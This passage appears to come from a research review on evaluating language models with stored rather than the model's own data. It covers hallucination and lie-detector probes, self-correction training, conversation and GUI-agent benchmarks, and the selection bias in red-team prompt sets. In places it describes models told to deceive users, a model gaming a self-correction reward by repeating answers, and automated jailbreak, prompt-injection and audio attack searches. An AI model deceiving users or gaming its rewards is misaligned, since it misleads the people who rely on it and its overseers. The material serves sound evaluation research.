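As a control, they measured only how similar the wording of the hallucinated answer was to that of the correct one. This control used none of a model's activations, yet it had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular dataset of hallucinations written by ChatGPT. It needs the correct answer, so it can't be used as a detector, but its score suggests that a probe with a similar AUC may have learned only how ChatGPT phrases invented answers.

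The paper's own probe, DRIFT, had an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu let the model answer freely, the AUC fell to 0.62. They attribute most of the drop to the answers in the prompt. But the change also replaced errors invented by ChatGPT with natural ones, which may be harder to detect, so the 0.34 drop can't be attributed to either cause alone. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, because both changes occur in deployment.

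Their broader conclusion is less secure. They call RAGTruth, a set of model responses to retrieved documents with human labels, an unsolved benchmark and state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. But their results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They used only 500 of the responses, 80% of them for training. DRIFT produces 49,164 numbers per response, roughly 120 times the number of training examples, so it might have failed for lack of data.

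### Detecting text by an unseen generator

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports much better results on RAGTruth, using a method that has no access to the model that wrote the response. A separate language model, the observer, processes the source documents, the question and the finished response without generating any text. The method averages the observer's activations over the response at one of its middle layers and compresses the average to 512 numbers. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the response contains something the documents don't support.

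Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 responses from six generators. On 2,700 new responses from the same six, its AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the observer. Asking the observer directly whether the response was supported gave an AUC between 0.418 and 0.728, although they tried only one wording of the question.

Borrowed data worked here. The observer had written none of the text, and one probe worked for six different models. CH-Wang and colleagues found an early hint of this result in their 2023 study. They also ran the 13-billion-parameter model's responses through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and found no significant difference in how well their probes detected hallucinations.

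All six generators were in the training data, so Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe with one left out. When they kept the amount of training data constant, the average AUC rose by 0.002 to 0.004. That test was a little too easy, because each set of documents comes with a response from all six generators, so the training data still included the test documents with the other five responses. When they also removed those documents from training, the AUC changed by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual generators. A new generator therefore seems to lower the AUC by at most about 0.02.

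The results for each generator, with the largest observer and all six generators in training, show more variation:

| Generator | Responses with a hallucination | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |

These average 0.857, compared with 0.894 when all the responses are pooled. Pooling raises the score because the probe gets credit for ranking a Llama response as more likely to be hallucinated than a GPT-4 response, which is often correct simply because Llama hallucinates more. A developer monitoring one model should expect a score closer to 0.857.

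A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. With the default cut-off of 0.5, the probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the pooled responses but only about 0.40 on each of the two GPT models. It was trained on data in which hallucinations were common, while GPT-4 produced only 42 in 450 responses. Each model needs its own threshold, and setting it requires some labelled responses from that model.

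All six generators date from 2023, and the same annotation rules cover both training and testing. On HaluEval, without further training, the probe's AUC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. Word overlap reaches 0.98 on the same question-answering test set, which makes the first range less impressive. The probe can't have learned HaluEval's quirks in training, but ChatGPT's made-up answers may be unusually easy to spot.

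### Why groundedness might transfer

One explanation is that groundedness, or whether a source supports an answer, depends on those two texts, and the observer has both. If the website gives 10 as the opening time and the answer gives 9, the answer is unsupported no matter which model wrote it. The rejections that SpecDec++ predicts, by contrast, depend on the probabilities of two particular models.

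A result from Rathmayr and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained other probes to predict whether an answer was correct, using at least 100,000 question-answering examples but no source documents. On RAGTruth, these probes had an AUC of 0.642 to 0.723, far below that of the probes trained on 15,090 responses with their documents. The two kinds of probe also differed in several other settings, which explain part of the gap but not all of it.

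Variety in the training data could also explain the transfer. When the researchers left out one generator, the probe still learned from five others, so the style of any single generator poorly predicted the label. Bakhtin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020, when adding Wikipedia to a classifier's training on books raised its accuracy on news from 63.5% to 73.6%. Training a groundedness probe on one generator and testing it on the other five would help distinguish these explanations. The probe should do nearly as well as one trained on five generators if groundedness transfers because it is visible in the text, but much worse if the transfer depends on variety.

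At least one set of lie detector experiments offers some evidence on this, because the lies were also visible in the text but the detector's training data came from a narrower source.

### Lies told on request

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect lies in responses to 65,000 invented situations. Each prompt contains a sensitive fact, such as a data breach at a hotel, and a question from someone who would want to know it. The dataset includes a truthful and a deceptive response to each prompt. People or leading commercial models wrote these responses, so they are off-policy for the Llama and Qwen models whose activations the probes read.

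The probes were close to perfect on more data of the same kind, with an AUC above 0.98 for every model. At a threshold that caught 90% of the lies, the probes for models with more than a billion parameters flagged less than 3% of the truthful responses.

The researchers then had Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive responses to the same prompts. A probe trained on the stored responses did much worse on these. With Llama 3.1 8B, at thresholds that caught nearly all the deceptive responses, it also flagged more than half of the truthful ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on Llama's own responses raised few false alarms on Llama's own text but did badly on the stored responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a detector meant for a model's own text should also train on that text.

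So a lie that contradicts the prompt is as visible as an unsupported summary, but the lie detector didn't transfer well. This only weakly favours variety as the explanation, because the two detectors also differ in other ways. The lie detector uses the activations at a single token near the end of the response, and in the groundedness experiments, using a single token instead of averaging over the response lowered AUC by at least 0.07.

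On-policy data does not necessarily solve the problem. The Llama models seldom lied on their own, so the researchers mostly had to ask them to. They added one of four instructions to the prompt, such as a request to be deceptive or a claim that the user was being tested. They sampled up to ten times until another model judged that they had one truthful and one deceptive response, then removed the instruction from the stored prompt. Between 27% and 29% of the deceptive responses came from prompts without an explicit request to deceive.

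Write $x$ for the original prompt, $c$ for the added instruction and $r$ for the response. An instructed lie is a sample from the first of these distributions, while the lies that matter after release come from the second:

$$r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, \text{lie}) \qquad\qquad r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \text{lie})$$

The parameters $\theta$ are the same, so both are the model's own text in the ordinary sense. But the instruction changes which lies the model tells. In one example, an assistant in a self-driving car has to answer a question about an advertising campaign that test audiences disliked. The instructed lie by Llama 3.1 8B includes stage directions for a nervous smile, nervous laughter and a lowered voice. A model that leaves out a bad test result to please a customer probably wouldn't write such stage directions, and a detector that relied on them would miss the omission.

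The size of the effect depends on how the mixture changes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of flat denials but only half of misleading omissions. If 80% of instructed lies are denials, it catches 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 89% of them. If only 20% of unprompted lies are denials, it catches 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of those. The model, the detector and the accuracy on each kind of lie are the same in both calculations. (The percentages are invented, though Hollinsworth and colleagues do count the omission of important details as deception.)

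On-policy text therefore removes signs that another writer produced it, but can still carry signs that the model was told to lie. Scoring a detector separately on lies the model told without instruction would show how much those remaining signs matter. Even those lies would be a selected group here, because the researchers kept sampling until they found one.

### Learning to correct stored mistakes

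Developers can also use stored errors to train a model to correct itself. They collect the model's wrong answers, pair each with a correct one, and train the model to produce the correct answer after reading the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the SCoRe method. Their model answered a problem, received a general request to look for mistakes, and answered again. The request didn't indicate whether the first answer was right.

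Without special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Ordinary fine-tuning on stored pairs of wrong and right answers prevented this drop, but accuracy rose only slightly between attempts, from 52.4% to 54.2%.

The same model had made the stored mistakes before fine-tuning began, so they were neither synthetic nor borrowed. Kumar and colleagues found that, as training went on, the model got better at correcting these stored first attempts, including ones held back from training, but worse at correcting its new first attempts. Fine-tuning had changed the model's first attempts, so the stored mistakes had become off-policy during the training that used them.

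SCoRe instead has the model write new first and second attempts throughout training and rewards it for correct answers. But the model can earn that reward by giving its best answer at once and then repeating it, so SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards a better second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The second trains both attempts together and adds a bonus when the second attempt corrects a wrong first one. The trained model scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. In a programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the gain between attempts rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

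SCoRe changes both the source of the mistakes and the training method, so these scores alone don't show how much each contributed. The comparison between stored and new first attempts is better evidence about the effect of the source, because it tests the same model on both. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* found that invented mistakes are no substitute for a model's own.

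## Do tests with reference histories predict performance on the model's own histories?

A test built on Gemini 1.5 Flash's stored mistakes would have shown steady improvement during fine-tuning, even as the model got worse at correcting its new mistakes. Many conversation tests have a similar flaw. They replay the questions from an old conversation but fill the history with correct answers instead of the model's own. This is teacher forcing with whole answers instead of tokens, so a mistake the model makes at one turn can't affect the next.

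### Three questions about a novelist

Suppose a passage describes a novelist whose first book, *Salt*, came out in 1961 and sold badly. Her second, *The Ferry*, came out in 1964, won a prize and became a film directed by Joan Hale. Two people once discussed the passage, and a test now puts their questions to a model:

| Stored question | Reference answer | Model's answer after the reference history | Model's answer after its own history |
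|---|---|---|---|
| Which of her novels won a prize? | The Ferry | Salt | Salt |
| When did it come out? | 1964, and a film followed | 1964 | 1961 |
| Who directed the film? | Joan Hale | Joan Hale | The passage doesn't say |

The model gets two answers right with the reference history and none with its own. But its second answer in the last column is correct if "it" means *Salt*, and the third question makes little sense because the model never mentioned a film. Someone who had just heard "Salt" and "1961" would have asked a different third question.

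So there are three ways to run the test. Write $Q_i^*$ and $A_i^*$ for the stored questions and answers, $A_i$ for the model's answers, and $Q_i$ for questions that a person asks after reading those answers. Before answering question $i$, the model reads:

- $Q_1^*, A_1^*, \dots, Q_i^*$ in reference-history evaluation
- $Q_1^*, A_1, \dots, Q_i^*$ in predicted-history evaluation
- $Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_i$ in a live conversation

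### People in conversation with four models

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared all three. The study used 100 passages from QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks about a passage that only the other can see. Crowdworkers asked each of four models 8 to 12 questions about a passage, then read it and judged the answers. Two more people checked each judgement, and the majority decided. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

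The automatic scores are F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The human scores are the percentage of answers that people judged correct:

| Evaluation | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Predicted history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live conversation (accuracy) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

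The live scores are higher partly because people accept correct answers that the stored reference doesn't include, so we can compare only how the models rank. With reference histories, GraphFlow beats BERT and ExCorD is clearly ahead of HAM. In live conversation, BERT beats GraphFlow, and ExCorD and HAM are level.

The change in ranking depends on which questions people asked. On questions that the passage could answer, GraphFlow did better than BERT even in live conversation, scoring 83.2% to BERT's 75.9%. BERT scored higher overall because it recognised 95.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with GraphFlow's 72.5%, and because these made up 34.6% of the questions people asked it, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow. With GraphFlow's mix of questions, BERT would have scored 0.794 × 75.9 + 0.206 × 95.2 = 79.9%, below GraphFlow's 81.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that GraphFlow gave people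 more to follow up on because it declined to answer less often.

Predicted-history evaluation ranks the four models in the same order as human evaluation, but perhaps for a different reason. Its questions are fixed, so it can't reproduce the change in what people ask. GraphFlow falls behind BERT in this evaluation largely because it recognised only 33% of unanswerable questions after its own answers, down from 59% after reference answers. Four models are also too few to validate a method. When Li and colleagues compared two models passage by passage, every automatic method agreed with people on which model did better less than 70% of the time.

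### Repairing the stored questions

Replacing the stored answers in an old conversation with the model's own can make later questions invalid. Li and colleagues examined 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the stored questions had become invalid. Of these, 44% contained a word such as "it" that no longer referred to the right thing, or to anything. For example, when a model could not name a band's first song, the next stored question was still "How did it fare?" Another 39% no longer fitted the conversation, and for the remaining 17% the correct answer had changed.

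This can happen even when the model makes no mistake. Of the questions with a broken reference, 37% followed an open question that the model had answered correctly, but with a different fact from the one in the stored answer.

Li and colleagues therefore rewrote some of the questions automatically. Their software works out what each "it" or "she" refers to, once with the reference history and once with the model's. If the two answers differ, it replaces the pronoun with the name from the reference history, so the second question about the novelist becomes "When did *The Ferry* come out?" In a manual check, the software found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. For most pairs of models, predicted-history evaluation agreed with people's judgments better with rewriting than without it, but not when comparing GraphFlow with HAM or ExCorD.

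Even if rewriting repaired every broken reference, about 13% of all the questions would still be invalid. The rewritten question also reveals that *The Ferry* is the answer to the first question, so the test again includes part of the reference history.

### The same choice in tests of chat models

Reference histories can also help a model by giving it good examples to follow. When *MT-Bench-101* (2024) tested ChatGLM3-6B on two clarification tasks, scores rose from turn to turn with reference replies in the history and fell with the model's own. The benchmark still uses reference histories, partly because the model's own replies make the stored dialogue incoherent. This is reasonable, but it means a rising score may come from the examples.

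Attempts to count inherited errors suggest they are common. *MT-Eval* (2024) examined 200 responses and attributed 48% of the problems to errors from earlier turns. The researchers had picked the responses whose scores dropped most from single-turn to multi-turn, so 48% isn't an estimate for ordinary conversation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced roughly 70% to 90% of wrong final answers to the model's previous replies, some of which were misleading without being wrong. A language model made these judgements by reading the transcripts, and nobody reran the conversations with different replies to check them.

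### Agents on recorded screens

An agent that operates a website or a phone has a further problem, because its actions determine which screen it gets next. The usual offline test uses a trajectory, a recording of a person's screens and actions. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes giving the agent a history reconstructed from the recording at every step and comparing its next action with the recorded one. Step accuracy is the share of actions that match. Because the history always comes from the recording, an agent that opens the wrong menu at step 3 still gets the right screen at step 4.

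This makes a long task look too easy, but comparing the agent with a single recording can also make it look worse than it is. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), about 41% of 1,294 successful runs left the expected path at least once, so they would fail a stored test that required every action to match. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that succeeded on 12% of tasks in recordings and 36% on live websites, and calls success on recordings a lower bound on true success. That holds only while the live site still works as it did in the recording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that 47% of 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset were invalid or had outdated recordings.

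Xue and colleagues built a live replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people judge six agents on it. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%, and the other four completed about 30%. Developers had reported nearly 90% for some agents on WebVoyager, but that benchmark is also live, so the gap is not evidence about reference histories. Xue and colleagues attribute it to WebVoyager's easy tasks and unreliable automatic judging. Operator succeeded by rechecking the requirements and correcting its own search filters, and it took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference. A stored test would count most of those extra steps as errors.

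Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested the same kinds of agent on recorded pages and live websites in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. On recorded pages, GPT-4V averaged 63% step accuracy, with people carrying out the actions it described, while a fine-tuned FLAN-T5 averaged 45%. On live websites, GPT-4V completed 51% of tasks and FLAN-T5 completed 9%. The tasks took about seven steps. If every step had to match the recording and matches were independent, an agent with 63% step accuracy would complete about 4% of tasks (0.63⁷). GPT-4V evidently often completed tasks in ways that the recordings didn't include.

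Step accuracy at least ranked those two correctly. *WebCanvas* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model trained on Mind2Web ranked in the opposite order on live sites from their order on the recordings. The live test took place a year later, so changes to the websites may partly explain the reversal.

### How closely do stored and live scores agree?

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compromise called Semi-Online Performance (SOP). It uses recorded phone tasks but keeps the model's own actions and reasoning in the history, and stops each task at the first action that doesn't match the recording. The score is the average of the share of each task completed before that point and the share of tasks completed in full.

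They compared SOP with success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working Android apps. They measured agreement with $R^2$, the share of the variation in live success that a straight-line fit explains. They report 0.934 for SOP, 0.470 for step accuracy on recordings from the same source, and 0.398 for step accuracy on another set. However, they don't give the number of models in the fit, and SOP's advantage is smaller in their published scores. For the nine models with all three scores, $R^2$ is about 0.71 for SOP and 0.50 for step accuracy on the first set. Adding two more results without step accuracy lowers the SOP figure to 0.57.

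It isn't clear that even this advantage comes from using the model's own history. SOP stops at the first action that differs from the recording, so until then the model sees the same screens as in the ordinary test and never has to deal with a mistake. The histories differ only in the model's own output, mainly its reasoning. SOP also changes the scoring, because an early mistake now loses credit for all the later steps. Applying the same stopping rule with reference histories would separate the two explanations.

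Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derived a condition under which step accuracy does guarantee live success. For tasks of at most $H$ steps,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

where $M$ is step accuracy and $\eta$ is the chance that the agent picks a valid action other than the recorded one. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a situation at some step and how often that situation occurs in the recordings. The agent must never reach a situation that the recordings lack.

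The formula shows why two agents with the same $M$ can perform differently, because one may take more of the valid alternatives or stay closer to familiar screens. But it is too loose to forecast a success rate. Every run of a ten-step task starts on the opening screen, which makes up a tenth of the recorded steps, so $C$ is at least 10. With $C$ that large, the formula guarantees nothing unless the agent picks a valid action more than 99% of the time.

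In practice the agreement was better than the formula suggests. Yang and colleagues first corrected their recordings, about 20% of which had errors in the actions or screen positions, and used 398 samples for the stored test. Here are their results beside those from UI-S1:

| Scores compared with AndroidWorld | Stored measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, as reported | Step accuracy | 0.47 |
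| Lu and colleagues, as reported | SOP | 0.93 |
| Lu and colleagues, nine models | Step accuracy | 0.50 |
| Lu and colleagues, nine models | SOP | 0.71 |
| Yang and colleagues, 13 single-model agents | Step accuracy | 0.75 |
| Yang and colleagues, checkpoints from training | Step accuracy | 0.58 |

(The figures for nine and 13 models come from calculations on the published scores.) Among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, the correlation was 0.89 for those trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and 0.63 for those trained without it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes live success easier to predict. The difference fits their theory, but their reported significance levels imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group, too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

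Part of the disagreement comes from the live tests. *UI-S1* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0% and 14.9% on AndroidWorld with two different prompts, while *GUI-Libra* reports 7.8%. No test with reference histories could predict all three scores, so the fairest comparisons keep the prompt and software fixed.

Another way to improve a stored test is to accept more answers. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list several correct actions for each step and describe the resulting scores as a good approximation to live scores. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's recordings of a task into one graph of screens, and the agent passes if its actions lead to the final screen. The agent can switch from one person's route to another's, but it can't recover by a route that nobody recorded.

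### Locating a fault at one step

Reference histories help locate where a model goes wrong, because every model faces the same situation and its own earlier mistakes can't affect the result. If a model answers the third question correctly after the reference history but not after its own, it can do that step and something earlier caused the failure. If it fails both times, the model needs to improve at that step.

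Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent matched 59% of the recorded actions when the instruction gave only the overall goal, and 85% when it also described the next action. The agent could therefore usually carry out an action that was described to it, and its main difficulty was deciding what to do next. But some of the 26-point gap must come from valid choices that the recording didn't include, since describing the next action also rules out the alternatives.

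Step accuracy can also screen out very weak models without live tests, since the agreement in the table is far from zero. But it can't replace measuring success on whole tasks when the candidates are close or when developers have trained a model on reference histories. When Lu and colleagues trained one model on such histories, its step accuracy rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%, a gain of about one task out of 116. Their final model and an existing one, AgentCPM-GUI, had similar step accuracies of 68.2% and 69.2%, but their model succeeded on 34.0% of live tasks and AgentCPM-GUI on 16.4%.

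## Do stored red-team prompts predict the deployed model's failures?

People or programs collect red-team data by trying to make a model fail, and they often keep only the attempts that worked, whereas nobody chose the tasks in the phone recordings because an agent had failed at them. If a developer later runs a new model on the red-team prompts, the test covers the old model's weaknesses. The new model can then score well even if it fails its users more often than the old one did.

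### How people and programs collect red-team data

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The chatbot, which ran on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, gave 18,444 offensive answers to the first half a million questions, a failure rate of 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing offensive answers. The failure rate rose above 40%, but by then 78% of the questions contained the same word.

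Both tests used the same chatbot, so the difference between 3.7% and 40% comes entirely from the questions. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot would offend its users, because no user wrote the questions. Perez and colleagues warn that a kind of failure with only a few examples in the test may be more common after release. The stored set also omits any failure the classifier misses.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instead paid 324 crowdworkers to converse with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The published set contains 38,961 attempts on 12 models, with four versions at each of three sizes. Three of the versions had a safety measure.

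About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. One model received 46% of the attempts because the researchers needed its replies to train another model to score harmfulness. Offering two replies gave workers twice as many chances to find a failure. If each reply independently fails 10% of the time, at least one of the two fails 19% of the time. The number of successful attempts in this set therefore depends heavily on the workers and the procedure.

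### Grading old replies or collecting new ones

A red-team record usually contains a prompt or conversation, the tested model's replies and a judgement of whether the attempt succeeded. A developer can grade the stored replies again, perhaps under a stricter policy. This describes the old model better but provides no information about a new one, which wrote none of the replies.

The developer can also send the stored prompts to the new model and grade its replies. These replies are on-policy, so this tests the new model, but only on inputs chosen because of how the old model responded.

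An attacker's later messages, like the stored questions in conversation tests, may no longer fit once the new model replies differently. Keeping the old model's replies in the history avoids this problem. But Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies tend to lead to more offensive replies, so the old replies may make the new model do worse than it would in a conversation of its own.

Results from fixed prompts may not hold against a live attacker, who can adapt. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, Ganguli and colleagues had found that showing a model examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant was an effective safety measure. When crowdworkers attacked the models in live conversations, models with these examples were not significantly harder to break than models without them. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI has since replaced a fixed jailbreak test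 with one in which the attacker can adapt over several turns.

### Worse in use, better on the stored set

Take a pool of 10,000 prompts that matches what users send. The old model fails half the time on 100 of them and 0.1% of the time on the other 9,900. Its true failure rate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.5 + 9{,}900 \times 0.001}{10{,}000} \approx 0.6\%$$

A team runs every prompt once and stores the ones that produced a failure. On average that is 50 of the 100 weak spots and about 10 of the remaining prompts. The old model has failed on every stored prompt, but if the team runs it again on the same prompts, it fails on only

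$$\frac{50 \times 0.5 + 9.9 \times 0.001}{59.9} \approx 42\%$$

The model hasn't changed, but many of the stored prompts made it fail the first time by chance, so it fails on fewer of them when they are rerun. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer who compares a new model with the original 100% would therefore see a large improvement even if the new model were an exact copy of the old one.

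Now the developer trains a new model that fails on the 100 weak spots only 0.1% of the time but fails on the other 9,900 prompts 1% of the time:

| Model | Failure rate on all 10,000 prompts | Failure rate on the stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, first run | 0.6% | 100% |
| Old model, run again | 0.6% | 42% |
| New model | 0.99% | 0.25% |

In use, the new model fails about 65% more often than the old model, yet its failure rate on the stored prompts is less than a hundredth as high.

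The same calculation works for any two models. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the old model fails on prompt $i$ and $q_i$ the chance that the new one does. Storing the prompts that failed once gives each prompt a chance $p_i$ of being in the set, so for a large pool the new model's expected score is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the true failure rates. The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts and negative if the new model does best where the old one did worst. The stored set gives the true rate only when the covariance is zero. To find out whether it is, the developer would have to test the new model on prompts that the old one handled well, and the team has thrown those away.

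A team that has run each prompt once doesn't know $p_i$. If it knew every $p_i$, it could correct for the selection by weighting each stored prompt by $1/p_i$. In the example, each of the ten or so stored prompts from outside the weak spots would count 1,000 times. About 90% of the time the new model would fail on none of them, and the estimate would be close to zero. A single failure among them would add 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it varies so much that it is nearly useless in any one test.

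### The model that helped build the test

Selection also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose a second model has the same true failure rate of 0.6%, but its 100 weak spots are scattered at random among the 10,000 prompts. It would fail on about 0.6% of the stored prompts, while the old model would fail on 42%, even though users would find the two equally reliable.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested for this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four sets of questions about language and common sense. They filtered the questions with AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. The remaining questions are hard for that particular model,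 which the researchers call the adversary.

Filtering lowered every model's accuracy, and stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. But when a test was filtered with a copy of a model, that model nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The copies were fine-tuned separately, so the shared weaknesses must come at least partly from pretraining. The choice of adversary also changed the order of the other models. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, so a few questions could change a model's rank.

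Phang and colleagues also examined ANLI, a test that people wrote by looking for questions a model would get wrong. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing should be right about a third of the time. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-large, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly lower. Difficulty alone shouldn't make a model do worse than guessing, so this looks like the effect of selecting questions that RoBERTa-large got wrong. However, only two of the models compared had served as adversaries for human writers, which Phang and colleagues say is too few for a firm conclusion.

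The same bias could affect OpenAI's current test of factual accuracy, which uses ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for errors. OpenAI reports that on these conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and its responses contained an error 3% less often. If some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.4's own, part of this improvement would appear even if the two models were equally accurate.

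### Do failures transfer to other models?

How badly selection distorts a score depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, measured the overlap for four models that take both sound and text as input. An automated search tried to make each model fail on 520 harmful objectives, revising its attempts up to 30 times. The researchers then replayed the successful cases on the other three models without any further revision:

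| Model tested | Cases from Audio Flamingo 3 | Cases from Qwen2-Audio | Cases from MiMo-Audio | Cases from GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | (87.9%) | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 59.7% | (74.2%) | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| MiMo-Audio | 60.0% | 37.1% | (68.1%) | 51.8% |
| GPT-Audio | 50.4% | 41.0% | 52.2% | (76.5%) |

The cases from Audio Flamingo 3 succeeded on the other models between 50.4% and 60.0% of the time, and across all four sources the range was 37.1% to 67.5%. So the models share many weaknesses, but a case that succeeds on one often fails on another.

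The figures in brackets give the success rate of the original search, including the objectives on which it failed. The other figures come from replays and count only cases that had already succeeded once. The difference between 87.9% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 60.0% for MiMo-Audio therefore does not measure the effect of changing models. Audio Flamingo 3 had by definition failed in 100% of the cases where the attack had succeeded against it, and a second run would probably give a lower figure. In a separate test with fixed attacks, its failure rate dropped from 86% to the low or mid 70s when the researchers raised only its sampling temperature.

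A fairer comparison counts all 520 objectives. Replaying the cases from Audio Flamingo 3 would make MiMo-Audio fail on about 53% of them (0.879 × 60.0%) and GPT-Audio on about 44%. A new search on each model succeeded on 68% of the objectives for MiMo-Audio and 75% for GPT-Audio. Which of the two looks safer also depends on the source of the stored cases. GPT-Audio did better than MiMo-Audio on the cases from Audio Flamingo 3 but slightly worse on those from Qwen2-Audio.

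Two older collections of fixed audio prompts succeeded on 10.7% to 31.2% of the objectives, while the search succeeded on 68.1% to 87.9%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave no credit to cases whose text looked harmful without the sound. The search had learned to satisfy that rule, but only a quarter of the prompts in one of the older collections did. Still, a model's low failure rate on a fixed set evidently doesn't mean it will withstand a persistent attacker.

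Attacks also transferred between models in public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that attacks worked best on the model they had originally broken but often worked on others too, and describes this as a risk that different systems will fail together. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later competition, notes that transfer may be exaggerated because participants could adapt a successful strategy from one model to the next. In that competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The number of failures in a stored set may therefore depend as much on how many attempts people made as on the model.

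Selecting prompts against several models reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used four small models to choose prompts from a large pool. It reports up to 81.8% effectiveness and that the prompts generalise to 13 other models, some newer and larger. These prompts are a harder test for a new model, but the model's measured failure rate still depends on how the researchers chose them.

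### Old prompts, newer models

Transfer between generations is harder to interpret because developers may have trained the newer model on the old failures. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, ran the same 726 adversarial prompts on four models and later on their successors. Professional red-teamers had written the prompts, half of which included an image, and human raters judged the replies:

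| Earlier model | Successful attacks | Successor | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

Pixtral 12B resisted the fewest attacks but still resisted more than a third, so the set can't consist only of prompts that had already worked against it. The older models therefore don't start with the same disadvantage as in the worked example. Two of the four successors did worse than their predecessors, so safety didn't improve with every release.

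The size of the changes is uncertain. Seventeen people rated the first set of replies and 12 rated the second, so some of the difference may come from stricter or more lenient raters. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also more harmful than their predecessors in a statistical model that allowed for individual raters, but its fit didn't fully converge. The table uses the rates in Ford and colleagues' appendix, which differ from those in their main text. With the main-text rates, the improvement in the Qwen models disappears.

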